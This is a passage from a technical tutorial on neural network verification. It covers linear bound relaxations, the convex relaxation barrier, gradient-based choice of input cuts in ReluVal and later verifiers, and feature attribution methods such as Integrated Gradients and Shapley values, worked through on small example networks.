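| Forward formulas | [0, 5] | links between relaxed neurons | one coefficient per input in each formula |
| Backward substitution | [0, 4.5] | the shape of ReLU between its lines | passes that grow with the square of the depth |
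| Noise symbols | [−1.25, 4.5] | the freedom to choose a lower slope | a new symbol for each unstable neuron |
| Fresh variable for q | [0, 4.5] | some links to older variables | a longer formula for each variable added |
| True range | [0, 4] | | |

These losses also explain why the methods have no fixed ranking. For example, backward substitution and zonotopes can't use Neurify's separate limits for the lower and upper formulas, so a forward pass may sometimes give tighter bounds.

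### How much tighter did the bounds become?

In 2018, Wang and colleagues reported that ReluVal's symbolic intervals reduced the error in output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain intervals. Later that year, they found that Neurify's relaxation cut the overestimation by an average of 59.64% more than symbolic intervals did.

If we applied both percentages in turn, only about 6% of the original overestimation would remain, but the paper's measurements on handwritten digits suggest a smaller gain. Wang and colleagues compared relaxation with plain intervals on three networks, letting each pixel change by up to 25 brightness steps. Relaxation reduced the average output width from 112 to 52, from 230 to 102 and, on the largest network, from 1,271 to 624. These widths include the true output range, which no sound method can remove, so halving the width may remove more than half of the overestimation.

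The tighter bounds let Neurify prove much more. On the collision-avoidance networks, it settled all 178 cases and was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal. It could also check a self-driving network with 30,000 inputs and over 10,000 ReLU neurons, where the property was that the steering angle should stay within 30 degrees of its original value when the image changed. Out of 220 cases, Neurify proved the property in 80, found violations in 82 and ran out of time on 58. When every pixel could change by one step, it proved the property for five of the ten images tested, but at two steps it proved it for only one.

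Another experiment separated the effect of splitting neurons from that of relaxation. It used 100 images and a digit network with 4,804 ReLU neurons:

| Allowed change per pixel | Unsettled with relaxation alone | Unsettled with splitting as well | Proved safe | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

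At 5 steps, splitting mostly produced proofs. At 25 steps, it settled 55 more images, all by finding violations. As the region grows, counterexamples become easier to find and proofs become harder, so the total number of settled cases is a poor measure of how tight the bounds are.

Neurify checked three networks on Drebin, a collection of Android apps described by 545,334 features. The property was that adding permissions to a malicious app should not make the network classify it as harmless. The paper's summary table lists 1,192 safe cases and 70 violations, but a more detailed table reverses the two labels. The summary is probably right, because the larger number falls as more changes are allowed, as the number of safe cases should.

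Kern and colleagues later tested how much fresh variables help on 180 collision-avoidance tasks, with a limit of 60 seconds each. DPNeurifyFV settled 178 of them in a total of 53 seconds. Without fresh variables, it settled 169 and took 1,391 seconds. With an older rule for choosing the variables, it also settled 178, in 76 seconds, so most of the gain came from having fresh variables at all. These networks have only five inputs, and DPNeurifyFV relies on cutting input intervals, so the result may not hold for images.

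Kouvaros and colleagues compute the same bounds faster by stopping backward substitution for a neuron once a partly completed pass proves that the neuron is stable, because it then no longer needs relaxing. On ResNet34, an image classifier with 21.8 million parameters, this reduced the running time by up to 35% with no loss of precision. The tests varied only the brightness of the whole image, which is much easier than varying every pixel independently. The savings shrink when the allowed change is large, since fewer neurons are stable. In one such case, on a smaller network, the extra checks made the program 18% slower.

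### The limit of relaxing neurons one at a time

Choosing better lines can tighten the bounds only to a limited extent. For an unstable neuron, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of ReLU is a triangle, bounded above by the usual upper line and below by the lines 0 and z. A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Neurify, CROWN and DeepPoly each use one upper and one lower line at a time, so their regions are at least as large as the triangle.

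Salman and colleagues proved that a broad class of methods that relax each neuron separately can't give tighter bounds than a linear solver that uses the triangle for every neuron. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. For g, the triangle gives [4, 6.67], the same bounds as CROWN. For h, it gives an upper bound of 4.5, the same as backward substitution.

To test whether the barrier matters in practice, the researchers computed the best bounds in this class by solving separate linear programs for each neuron's limits. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for digit-classification networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of test images that the network can be made to misclassify by changing each pixel by at most ε. The exact solver's result is given as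 a range where it ran out of time on some images.

| Training | ε | Robust error (exact solver) | Upper bound with triangles | Upper bound with a faster relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Training that uses relaxation bounds | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

On the first two networks, the triangles improve on the faster method by about 10 percentage points but stay at least 17 points above the true error. Choosing better lines would not close that gap. On the third network, the barrier hardly matters because training has made the bounds tight. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier may not be a problem for people who can train their network this way.

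### Constraints that link neurons

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately. In h, the triangles allow p = 2 and q = 1 at a = b = 1, although q is really 0 there. The joint constraint p + q ≤ 2 rules this out. It holds because if both neurons are on, their sum is 2a, which is at most 2, and if only one is on, the sum is a + b or a − b, which is also at most 2. We can rewrite the earlier upper bound, 3p/2 + q/2 + 1, as p + (p + q)/2 + 1. Since p ≤ 2 and p + q ≤ 2, this is at most 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is exact.

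The k-ReLU method (2019) computes such constraints for groups of up to k unstable neurons. It can't improve the bound for g, which has only one unstable neuron. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof that triangles can't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers, so rewriting g as a different ReLU network would not make its triangle bounds exact. The paper therefore studies a stronger kind of joint relaxation, which can also link an unstable neuron to stable ones.

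Another solution for g is to relax the neuron in terms of its separate inputs instead of their difference. If w = ReLU(x − y), then everywhere in the box

w ≤ x/2 − y + 3

When the neuron is on, w = x − y, and the inequality holds because x is at most 6. When it is off, w = 0, and the inequality holds because y is at most 5 and x is at least 4. Adding y to both sides shows that g is at most x/2 + 3, and so at most 6. Together with CROWN's lower bound of 4, this gives the exact range without splitting. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses inequalities of this kind in a fast bound propagation algorithm, which computes sound bounds layer by layer. In the paper's experiments, this algorithm outperformed the best possible method restricted to triangles.

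The inequality for w is also an example of a cutting plane. Exact solvers often give each unstable neuron a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. To get a bound quickly, they temporarily let this variable take fractional values. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that holds for every actual input but excludes some of the impossible fractional solutions. At (6, 5), for instance, the triangle allows w to be as large as 5/3, while the new inequality limits it to its true value of 1. Kouvaros and colleagues note that newer verifiers take cuts from such solvers and add them to bound propagation.

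Joint constraints take a lot of computation because there are so many possible groups of neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes computing them for only a few selected neurons and relaxing the rest separately. Like the use of fresh variables, this adds computation only where the lost links are likely to matter.

Even unlimited joint constraints within each layer don't always give exact bounds. In a counterexample by Mao, Zhang and Vechev, a layer has two neurons whose values, u₁ and u₂, can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never the midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The network's true minimum output is 1. But a convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain (1, 1), where the output would be 0. So no method that passes a convex region from layer to layer can prove a lower bound above 0. Mao,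 Zhang and Vechev extend the result to constraints that span any fixed number of layers, and show that the error can be arbitrarily large.

Joint relaxation can provably become exact if we add suitable ReLU neurons that leave the network's function unchanged, or if we divide the input region into convex pieces. Joint relaxation needs fewer pieces than separate relaxation, but a verifier still has to choose where to divide the region.

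## How does measuring influence over a region help to bound the output?

When the bounds over a whole input region are too loose, a verifier has to divide the region, and which input it cuts can determine whether the proof succeeds. With plain intervals, cutting y proved the safety property for f, but cutting x did not. ReluVal chooses which input to cut by estimating how strongly each one can influence the output. The gradient at a single point may miss an effect elsewhere in the region, so ReluVal computes bounds on the gradient over the whole region.

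### Bounding a gradient over a region

A ReLU neuron has slope 1 when it is on and slope 0 when it is off. The forward pass that bounds the output also gives lower and upper limits for each neuron, and these limits determine which slopes are possible. Wang and colleagues record them as an interval:

- [1, 1] if the neuron is always on;
- [0, 0] if it is always off;
- [0, 1] if it may be unstable.

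A second pass runs backwards from the output to the inputs. It starts with the weights of the last layer, multiplies each by the slope interval of its neuron, multiplies the results by the weights of the previous layer, and adds up the contributions that reach the same neuron or input. Training computes gradients the same way, but with numbers instead of intervals.

In f, both neurons are always on, so the gradient is exactly 2 − 1 = 1 in x and 3 − 1 = 2 in y. In g, the neuron that receives x − y is unstable, so its slope interval is [0, 1]. The neuron that receives y is always on. The backward pass gives

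- gradient in x: [0, 1] × 1 = [0, 1]
- gradient in y: [0, 1] × (−1) + 1 = [0, 1]

Every slope a neuron takes in the region lies in its recorded interval, and interval arithmetic covers every sum and product of those slopes. The final intervals therefore contain the gradient wherever the gradient exists in the region. Where a neuron switches, the gradient jumps between values that the intervals also contain.

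Gradient intervals can prove that the output doesn't depend on an input, even when output intervals can't. When the weight on f's second neuron is −3, both neurons are still always on, and the gradient in y is 3 − 3 = 0 throughout the region. This proves that y has no effect there, although plain intervals gave the output a width of 24 when only y varied. The contributions of the two paths cancel exactly because the backward pass adds them as numbers. With unstable neurons it has to add intervals, which brings back the dependency problem.

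### From gradients to the smear

A steep gradient matters little if the input hardly varies. ReluVal therefore multiplies the largest possible size of the gradient by the width of the input's interval:

smear of input j = (largest |gradient in j| over the region) × (upper limit of j − lower limit of j)

Wang and colleagues took this measure from earlier work on solving equations with interval arithmetic. It is also a sound bound on influence, because if only input j changes, the output can't change by more than the steepest slope times the change in j.

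| Network and input | Gradient interval | Smear | Largest actual change when only this input moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, x | [1, 1] | 2 | 2 |
| f, y | [2, 2] | 8 | 8 |
| g, x | [0, 1] | 2 | 2 |
| g, y | [0, 1] | 4 | 1 |
| f with the altered weight, x | [−1, −1] | 2 | 2 |
| f with the altered weight, y | [0, 0] | 0 | 0 |

At each step, ReluVal halves the interval of the input with the largest smear. For f, that input is y, and halving its interval is enough to prove the safety property with plain intervals.

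The pseudocode that Wang and colleagues printed for this step differs from the formula in their text, which uses the gradient's absolute value. The pseudocode multiplies the width by the upper limit of the gradient interval and ignores the lower limit. This makes no difference for f or g, whose gradients are never negative. But if we swap the signs in f's last layer, so that the output is −x − 2y, the smears are still 2 and 8, while the pseudocode gives scores of −2 and −8. It would select x instead of y, or neither input if the search for the largest score started from zero. The pseudocode can select the wrong input whenever a gradient's lower limit is further from zero than its upper limit. It may just be a simplification of the formula.

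### When the largest smear picks the wrong cut

For g, the smears are 2 for x and 4 for y, so ReluVal would cut y. The better cut depends on how the verifier bounds the pieces. The table gives the combined output range after one cut through the middle, computed with the methods of the previous section.

| Bounding method | No cut | Cut x at 5 | Cut y at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [1, 10] | [1, 10] | [2, 8] |
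| ReluVal's symbolic intervals | [1, 10] | [1, 9] | [3, 8] |
| Neurify's parallel lines | [3.5, 6.67] | [3.4, 6] | [3.75, 6.5] |
| CROWN's lines | [4, 6.67] | [4, 6] | [4, 6.5] |
| True range | [4, 6] | [4, 6] | [4, 6] |

With either kind of interval, cutting y is clearly better because it narrows the input that both neurons share. With linear relaxation, cutting x gives the narrower range, and with CROWN's lines that range is exact. When x is at least 5, the first neuron is always on and the output is exactly x. The neuron remains unstable only where x is at most 5, and the relaxation error there is too small to raise the upper bound above 6. After a cut in y, the half with the unstable neuron still contains x = 6, so the error raises the upper bound to 6.5.

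Even with Neurify's lines, the better cut depends on the property we want to prove. Cutting y would prove that g stays above 3.6, but cutting x would not. Cutting x lowers the lower bound from 3.5 to 3.4, because the verifier draws a new line for the half where the neuron is unstable. The old bound still holds on both halves, so a verifier that keeps it gets [3.5, 6].

The smear also ranks the two inputs' influence in the wrong order. Moving x alone can change g by 2, but moving y alone can change it by at most 1. Tighter gradient bounds wouldn't help, because the gradient in y does reach 1, though only in the small triangle where y exceeds x. The smear is calculated as if this steepest slope held across the whole width. A small smear proves that an input has little effect, but the input with the largest smear isn't necessarily the most influential.

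### What the sign of a gradient can prove

For g, the sign of the gradient is more useful than its size. Both gradient intervals are [0, 1], so g never decreases when either input grows. Its minimum is therefore at the corner where both inputs are smallest, and its maximum is at the corner where both are largest. Running the network at (4, 1) and (6, 5) gives the exact range, 4 to 6, without any cut.

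This works even though one neuron is unstable. That instability limited triangle relaxation to [4, 6.67], but the monotonicity argument avoids the limit because it doesn't replace the neuron with lines. It needs only the signs of the gradients, so the gradient intervals can be quite loose as long as they don't cross zero.

If the output is monotonic in only some of the inputs, Wang and colleagues replace the interval of each of those inputs with its two endpoints, so the verifier has fewer intervals to cut. For example, if the output is monotonic in two of five inputs, the verifier can compute an upper bound by fixing those two at the endpoints that give the higher output. It then needs to cut only the intervals of the other three.

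When a gradient interval contains zero, splitting the input interval can sometimes make the function monotonic on each piece. For example, |y − 3| with y in [1, 5] has the gradient interval [−1, 1]. If we split the input interval at 3, the function is monotonic on each half, so evaluating it at 1, 3 and 5 gives the exact range.

### ReluVal on the collision-avoidance networks

The main test of these ideas in 2018 used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The inputs are the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system advises the action with the lowest score.

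Wang and colleagues checked 15 safety properties, ten of them from the paper that introduced Reluplex, and compared running times with that verifier. Four of the properties show how much the results varied:

| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 443,560 s | 14,603 s | over 30 times |
| 2 | 123,420 s | 117,243 s | about the same |
| 6 | 220,331 s | 47 s | 4,729 times |
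| 12 | 2,556 s | 0.1 s | 24,580 times |

The paper reports an average speedup of 200 times, but this figure depends heavily on how one averages. Across all 15 properties, Reluplex took at least 1.5 million seconds in total and ReluVal took about 178,000, so ReluVal was roughly 8.5 times faster. The speedup tended to be smallest on the properties that took ReluVal longest. ReluVal also ran on several processor cores at once, which is much harder to do with a solver like Reluplex.

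ReluVal found a violation in each of 40 cases where one existed. An attack that follows gradients from individual points found violations in 24 of those cases with 50 starting points, and in only six with ten.

An ablation, in which the researchers measured the contribution of each component, gave these savings:

| Component | Reduction in average depth | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|
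| Symbolic intervals | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Choosing the input by its influence | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotonicity | 0.497% | 16.91% |

Depth is the number of successive cuts that lead to a piece. Each further level can double the number of pieces, so a small reduction in depth can save a lot of time. Removing four or five levels from a full tree of cuts reduces the work by 94% to 97%. These savings are averages according to the table's caption, but according to the text, influence-guided cuts saved "up to" 96.04%, so the typical gain may be smaller.

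Wang and colleagues compared choosing inputs by influence with cutting them in a fixed order, which ignores both their widths and their gradients. A rule that always cuts the widest interval might have achieved much of the same saving, but they didn't test one. The ablation therefore shows that the choice of input matters a great deal, but not how much the gradient contributes to a good choice.

Another experiment came closest to an explanation. One network was supposed to advise a strong right turn at every distance between 400 and 10,000, with both angles and both speeds fixed. ReluVal divided this range into 262,144 pieces and kept checking after it found violations. It proved that the network gives the correct advice at every distance from 400 to 6,402.36, and it found at least one violation in nearly every piece beyond that.

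A person can use this result to find the distance at which the network's behaviour changes. On the safe side of that distance, the guarantee covers every value, not just a sample. It is weaker on the other side, because a piece with one violation may also contain distances where the advice is correct. The result holds only for one combination of angles and speeds, and it doesn't explain why the behaviour changes at 6,402.36. Measuring influence played no part in choosing the cuts, because only one input varied.

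### Tighter bounds on gradients

Later researchers bounded gradients more tightly, often to compute a local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in the region. If we measure input change by the input that moves most, then for a network with one output, the constant is the largest value of |gradient in x| + |gradient in y| + … anywhere in the region.

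For f, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3. For g, the intervals allow both gradients to be 1, which gives a sum of 2. But if s is the slope of the unstable neuron, the gradient is s in x and 1 − s in y, so the sum is always 1. The interval result is too large because the dependency problem also occurs in the backward pass.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, solve this problem the way verifiers had for outputs, by carrying formulas through the network instead of intervals. For g, their method keeps the two occurrences of s together and gives exactly 1. The hard case is an unstable neuron where the gradient J arriving from the later layers may be positive or negative. The product sJ then lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). The upper limit is shaped like a ReLU and the lower limit like an upside-down ReLU, so they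 bound the product with one straight line above and one below. They prove that no other pair of lines is tighter.

On a small network with 32 neurons per hidden layer, an exact method gave a Lipschitz constant of 12.13 and the paper's method gave 12.28. The exact method could not handle larger networks. The table compares the paper's average upper bounds for 100 test images with those from RecurJac, an earlier method with looser bounds, and from the simplest approach, which multiplies together a measure of each layer's size.

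| Network | Multiplying layer sizes | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, three fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 |
| Digits, four-layer convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 |
| CIFAR-10, six-layer convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |
| TinyImageNet, six-layer convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 |

Splitting unstable neurons for up to a minute reduced the first bound further, from 688 to 397, but barely changed the second. The bounds for photographs are many times tighter than before but still very large. Since nobody knows the exact values, we can't tell how much of these bounds is looseness and how much is real sensitivity.

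Shi and colleagues also used gradient bounds to describe a network's behaviour. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they let one feature vary over its full range in the data, held the others fixed, and checked whether the gradient interval stayed above zero. They proved that the network's confidence in a high income always rises with weekly working hours for 98% of the people, with education for 58% and with age for 40%. For capital gains and losses, the figures were only 5% and 7%.

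These statements about the network hold for every value of the feature, not only those in the data, and a loan applicant or a regulator could understand them. The low figures are harder to interpret, because a gradient interval may contain zero only because it is loose. Shi and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the network learned little monotonicity in capital gains and losses, but on the same network, RecurJac's wider intervals proved nothing about capital gains.

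Influence is much easier to bound over a small region. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) works through the layers in order. At each layer, it bounds how far every neuron can move from its value at the centre of the region, then uses this to narrow the range of possible slopes. Computing time grows only linearly with the number of layers. As the region shrinks around a point, the bound approaches the size of the exact gradient there. This makes sense for a ReLU network, because no neuron switches in a small enough region around most points.

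Limits on the gradient can themselves be formulas in the inputs. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, needed such formulas to check networks that certify the safety of a control system. The certificate depends on how fast the network's output changes as the system moves, and therefore on the gradient. Computing it means multiplying quantities that both vary over the region, which doesn't give a weighted sum. They replace each product uv with linear bounds. If u is at least u₀ and v is at least v₀, then (u − u₀)(v − v₀) can't be negative, so

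uv ≥ u₀v + v₀u − u₀v₀

The method also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh. It checked one network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons in 1.66 seconds, while a general-purpose solver took 635 seconds. A harder problem with a network of the same size took 36 minutes and involved about three million regions.

Gradient intervals can also help to train a network to ignore an input. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, use images in which someone has marked the irrelevant parts. An older method penalises the gradient in those parts, but only at the training images. One of their new methods penalises an upper bound on how much that gradient can change when the irrelevant parts vary. They tested both on digits with an added misleading cue and measured accuracy on the group of images that the network handled worst. Ordinary training reached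 22.4%, the older penalty 85.4% and the new one 94.7%. They acknowledge that interval bounds on gradients are always loose, but a loose upper bound still works as a penalty because lowering it limits the true value. On photographs of skin lesions, a simpler version that only samples random changes did better, with 78.2% against the interval method's 71.5%. They report no results for the interval method on their largest image collection.

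### How verifiers choose a cut now

Input cutting remains common where networks have few inputs, as in control. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading verifier that can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It cuts either the longest side of a box or the input to which the bound is most sensitive. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the same two options. Finding the longest side takes little computation but ignores how the network depends on each input. The sensitivity-based method typically uses the coefficients of the current symbolic bound to estimate how much a cut would improve the bound.

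We can try a simple version of this on g by multiplying each coefficient by the width of its input. Neurify's upper formula is 5x/6 + y/6 + 5/6, so the scores are 5/6 × 2 = 1.67 for x and 1/6 × 4 = 0.67 for y. The higher score selects x, and splitting it gives the narrower range with linear relaxation, while both the smear and the longest side select y. The coefficients come from an approximation of the network over the whole box, so the steep slope in one small corner has less weight.

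Even an exact measure of influence can lead to cutting the wrong input, because the aim is to reduce the error in the bound. In f with the altered weight, y has no effect on the output and its smear is zero. But plain intervals give an output range of [−22, 12], and cutting y narrows it to [−16, 6], while cutting x narrows it only to [−20, 10]. Most of the error comes from y, because plain intervals don't account for the cancellation.

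Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) make the same distinction in *Out of the Shadows*. They point out that a large local gradient doesn't guarantee a tighter bound after the cut, so they score each input by how the size of the computed output set responds to it. For the intervals above, this gives the right answer, y, because the computed width is 5 times the width of x plus 6 times the width of y, or 10 + 24. Their score worked better than the local gradient on the collision-avoidance networks.

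Some regions have no good cut along any single input. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives the example of a network that computes max(x, y) with both inputs in [0, 1], where the goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. However often a verifier halves the range of x or y, the box that contains the corner (1, 1) still has an unstable neuron and an upper bound slightly above 1. A single cut along the line x = y makes the neuron stable on both sides and completes the proof. Monotonicity would also prove the bound, without any cuts, because both gradients lie in [0, 1], so the output is largest at (1, 1), where it equals 1.

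The DCut verifier needed fewer pieces than ReluVal in 93.5% of the collision-avoidance tests. In one test it proved the property with 64 pieces, while ReluVal used 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.6% of the tests, since each slanted cut requires a linear solver. DCut also uses Neurify's tighter relaxation, so the slanted cuts may not be the only reason it needed fewer pieces.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) notes that many recent verifiers split ReLU neurons instead of inputs. These verifiers must also choose which neuron to split, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) stresses that a solver reaches an answer much sooner with good splits than with poor ones. The usual rules for choosing estimate how much fixing a given neuron as on or off would improve the output bound.

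*BernBRS* (2026), a method for networks with polynomial activation functions, compares inputs and neurons directly by estimating how much splitting each one would reduce the remaining gap. If an input has the highest estimate, the method cuts the region in two. Otherwise, it splits several neurons together. Splitting p neurons in every combination could produce 3^p cases, but the method's nested splits produce at most 2p + 1.

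## What do influence scores computed from examples measure?

The smear bounds how much an input can change the output anywhere in a region. To explain a particular decision, researchers usually compute a different kind of influence score. They run the network, or take its gradient, at a limited number of chosen points and combine the results into one number per input. This takes much less computation than a proof, but different methods can give conflicting scores for the same decision. To see why, we can score x and y in g at the point (6, 5), where the output is 6.

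### Following the gradient along a line

The simplest score for an input is the gradient. If F is the network's function, the score of input i is ∂F/∂xᵢ at the point we want to explain. Near (6, 5), x is larger than y and g equals x, so the scores are 1 for x and 0 for y.

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the input's value, xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ, which gives 6 and 0. In a plain weighted sum, this product is the amount the input adds to the total. But the product measures each input relative to zero, so it depends on where the input's scale has its zero point. If we convert a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjust the network to match, the outputs stay the same but the score changes. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) uses the same example to explain why some researchers require scores not to change in this way.

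Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients so that an input still gets credit when the output has levelled off. The user chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of whatever the network responds to, such as a black image. The score is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The score for input i is this average multiplied by the distance input i moves along that line. To approximate the integral, a program averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line.

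Let the baseline for g be (4, 1). The points on the line from the baseline to (6, 5) are (4 + 2α, 1 + 4α), so x − y = 3 − 2α. This difference never drops below 1, so g equals x all along the line. The scores are 2 × 1 = 2 for x and 4 × 0 = 0 for y.

### Switching inputs one at a time

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. For a network, we start at the baseline and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each step. An input's score is its average contribution over all n! orders:

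φᵢ = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(inputs before i, plus i) − v(inputs before i)]

Here v(S) is the output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. With two inputs there are only two orders:

| Order | Output of g | Credit to x | Credit to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, then y | 4 → 6 → 6 | 2 | 0 |
| y, then x | 4 → 5 → 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.5 | 0.5 |

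Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies once we have fixed v:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all inputs) − v(no inputs).
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two other value functions, each score is the same weighted sum of the scores for those functions.
- Nullity: an input that never changes v gets zero.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always change v by the same amount get equal scores.

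### Two ways to divide the same change

Both methods divide the output's change from 4 to 6 among the inputs, so each method's scores add up to 2. Along the line in Integrated Gradients, the output's rate of change is the sum of each input's gradient times the rate at which that input changes. Adding this up over the whole line gives the total change, and each score is one input's part of that total. In the Shapley calculation, the steps in any order lead from the baseline output to the actual output, so the contributions in each order add up to 2, and the inputs' average contributions do too.

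Each order in the Shapley calculation is also a path, but it follows the edges of the box instead of the diagonal. The diagonal never enters the triangle where y exceeds x. Y's half point comes from the path that switches y first, which passes through a corner of that triangle at (4, 5).

Integrated Gradients therefore measures each input's share of the change in the output when all inputs move together at a steady pace. The Shapley value measures the average effect of switching one input after a random selection of the others has switched. Neither score gives the output we would get if y alone had stayed at its baseline. We can find that by running the network at (6, 1), where the output is still 6.

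Sundararajan and colleagues found the same disagreement for the function that returns the smaller of two numbers, and wrote that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective". They proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But the Shapley value, which averages over several paths, satisfies the same axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly points out that newer uniqueness proofs for Integrated Gradients each fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

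The axioms rule out some errors. Both scores depend only on the function the network computes, so they would stay the same if g were rewritten as a single maximum. That rewriting changed the sets of names in Hill and Dalle's dependence tracing.

### Replacing an input with random values

In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) wanted to find out which correlated inputs a decision system uses. Their example is a moving company that hires with the help of a program. Men can lift heavier weights on average, so gender is correlated with the program's decisions even if the program considers only lifting ability.

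Their measure, Quantitative Input Influence (QII), starts with a quantity of interest Q, such as the share of women the program approves. It then replaces one input with values drawn at random from the data, independently of the other inputs:

influence of input i = Q(real data) − Q(data with input i replaced)

The replacement breaks the correlation. If the program ignores gender, randomising gender doesn't change the output, so its influence is zero. If we take the output of g at (6, 5) as Q and draw values evenly from the box, replacing y leaves the output at 6, while replacing x lowers the average output to 5.25, so the scores are 0.75 for x and 0 for y.

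To test QII, Datta and colleagues trained classifiers on US census data to predict income, and on a youth survey to predict arrests. None of the classifiers was a neural network, but QII needs only inputs and outputs, so it works the same way for any model. They trained each classifier once with gender as an input and once without. These are the results for logistic regression on the income data:

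| Measured link between gender and prediction | Gender is an input | Gender is not an input |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| Correlation | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| QII | 0.036 | 0 |

The zero follows from the definition, not from the experiment. The experiment shows that the correlation hardly changes when the classifier no longer receives gender as an input, so the correlation can't be used to tell whether the classifier uses gender. In another test, the researchers assigned people to random ZIP codes and made the classifier reject everyone in the protected group in some of them. The measured influence of gender rose almost in proportion to the share of such ZIP codes. This is stronger evidence because the researchers knew how much discrimination they had added.

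Changing one input at a time often doesn't reveal influence. If a program approves only people who are both old and rich, changing only the age or only the income of a young, poor applicant has no effect. For more than half of the 19,537 people in the census test, no single input influenced their classification. Datta and colleagues therefore also randomised sets of inputs and used the Shapley value to average the effect each input added. They considered the Shapley value's linearity axiom hard to justify for influence, so they relied on a proof that uses monotonicity instead. Monotonicity means that if an input contributes at least as much to every set in one situation as in another, its score can't be lower in the first.

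One of their reports concerned a 23-year-old man from Vietnam with capital gains of $14,344. The classifier predicted a low income for him, although only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. The largest contributions to the prediction came from his marital status, family relationship and education, rather than from his ethnicity or country, as he might have suspected.

### Impossible people and unused inputs

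Randomising inputs separately, like the ecologists' procedure of varying one input at a time, can produce combinations that the training data don't contain. Frye and colleagues give the example of someone who has never married but whose relationship is "husband". We may learn little about the network's normal behaviour from its output for such a person. Frye and colleagues prefer to draw the missing inputs from people who have the same known inputs.

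This solves one problem, but it can also give an input credit that belongs to a correlated input. For example, f with the altered weight computes −x and ignores y. If y always increased with x in the data, knowing either would be enough to predict the output, so by symmetry each would get half the credit.

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data and computed Shapley scores for its inputs in two ways. When they randomised inputs separately, marital status scored higher than relationship. When they used realistic combinations of inputs, the two scores were equal. They then dropped the symmetry axiom and averaged only over orders in which age, sex, race and native country came before everything else. Sex, which had a fairly small score in the ordinary Shapley calculation, now had the largest, worth about 3 percentage points of the network's 85% accuracy, although the network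 was the same each time. The other versions also describe relationships in the data, so separate randomisation is the better choice for finding out what a network uses.

Retraining a network can change how much it relies on each of several correlated inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that if equally good models differ in this way, no ranking of those inputs can be complete, faithful to each model and stable across models. The proof does not rule out a faithful ranking for one particular network.

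### Averaging gradients, including inside the network

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, average the gradient over a distribution P of inputs that the user chooses. They call the result distributional influence. It can also score hidden neurons. A slice cuts the network into a first part, which computes hidden values z from the inputs, and a second part, which computes the output from z. The influence of neuron j is

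χⱼ = average over inputs x drawn from P of ∂(output)/∂zⱼ

If we cut the network at its inputs and P is a single point, the influence score is the ordinary gradient. If P is instead spread evenly along the line from a baseline to the input, the score is Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication.

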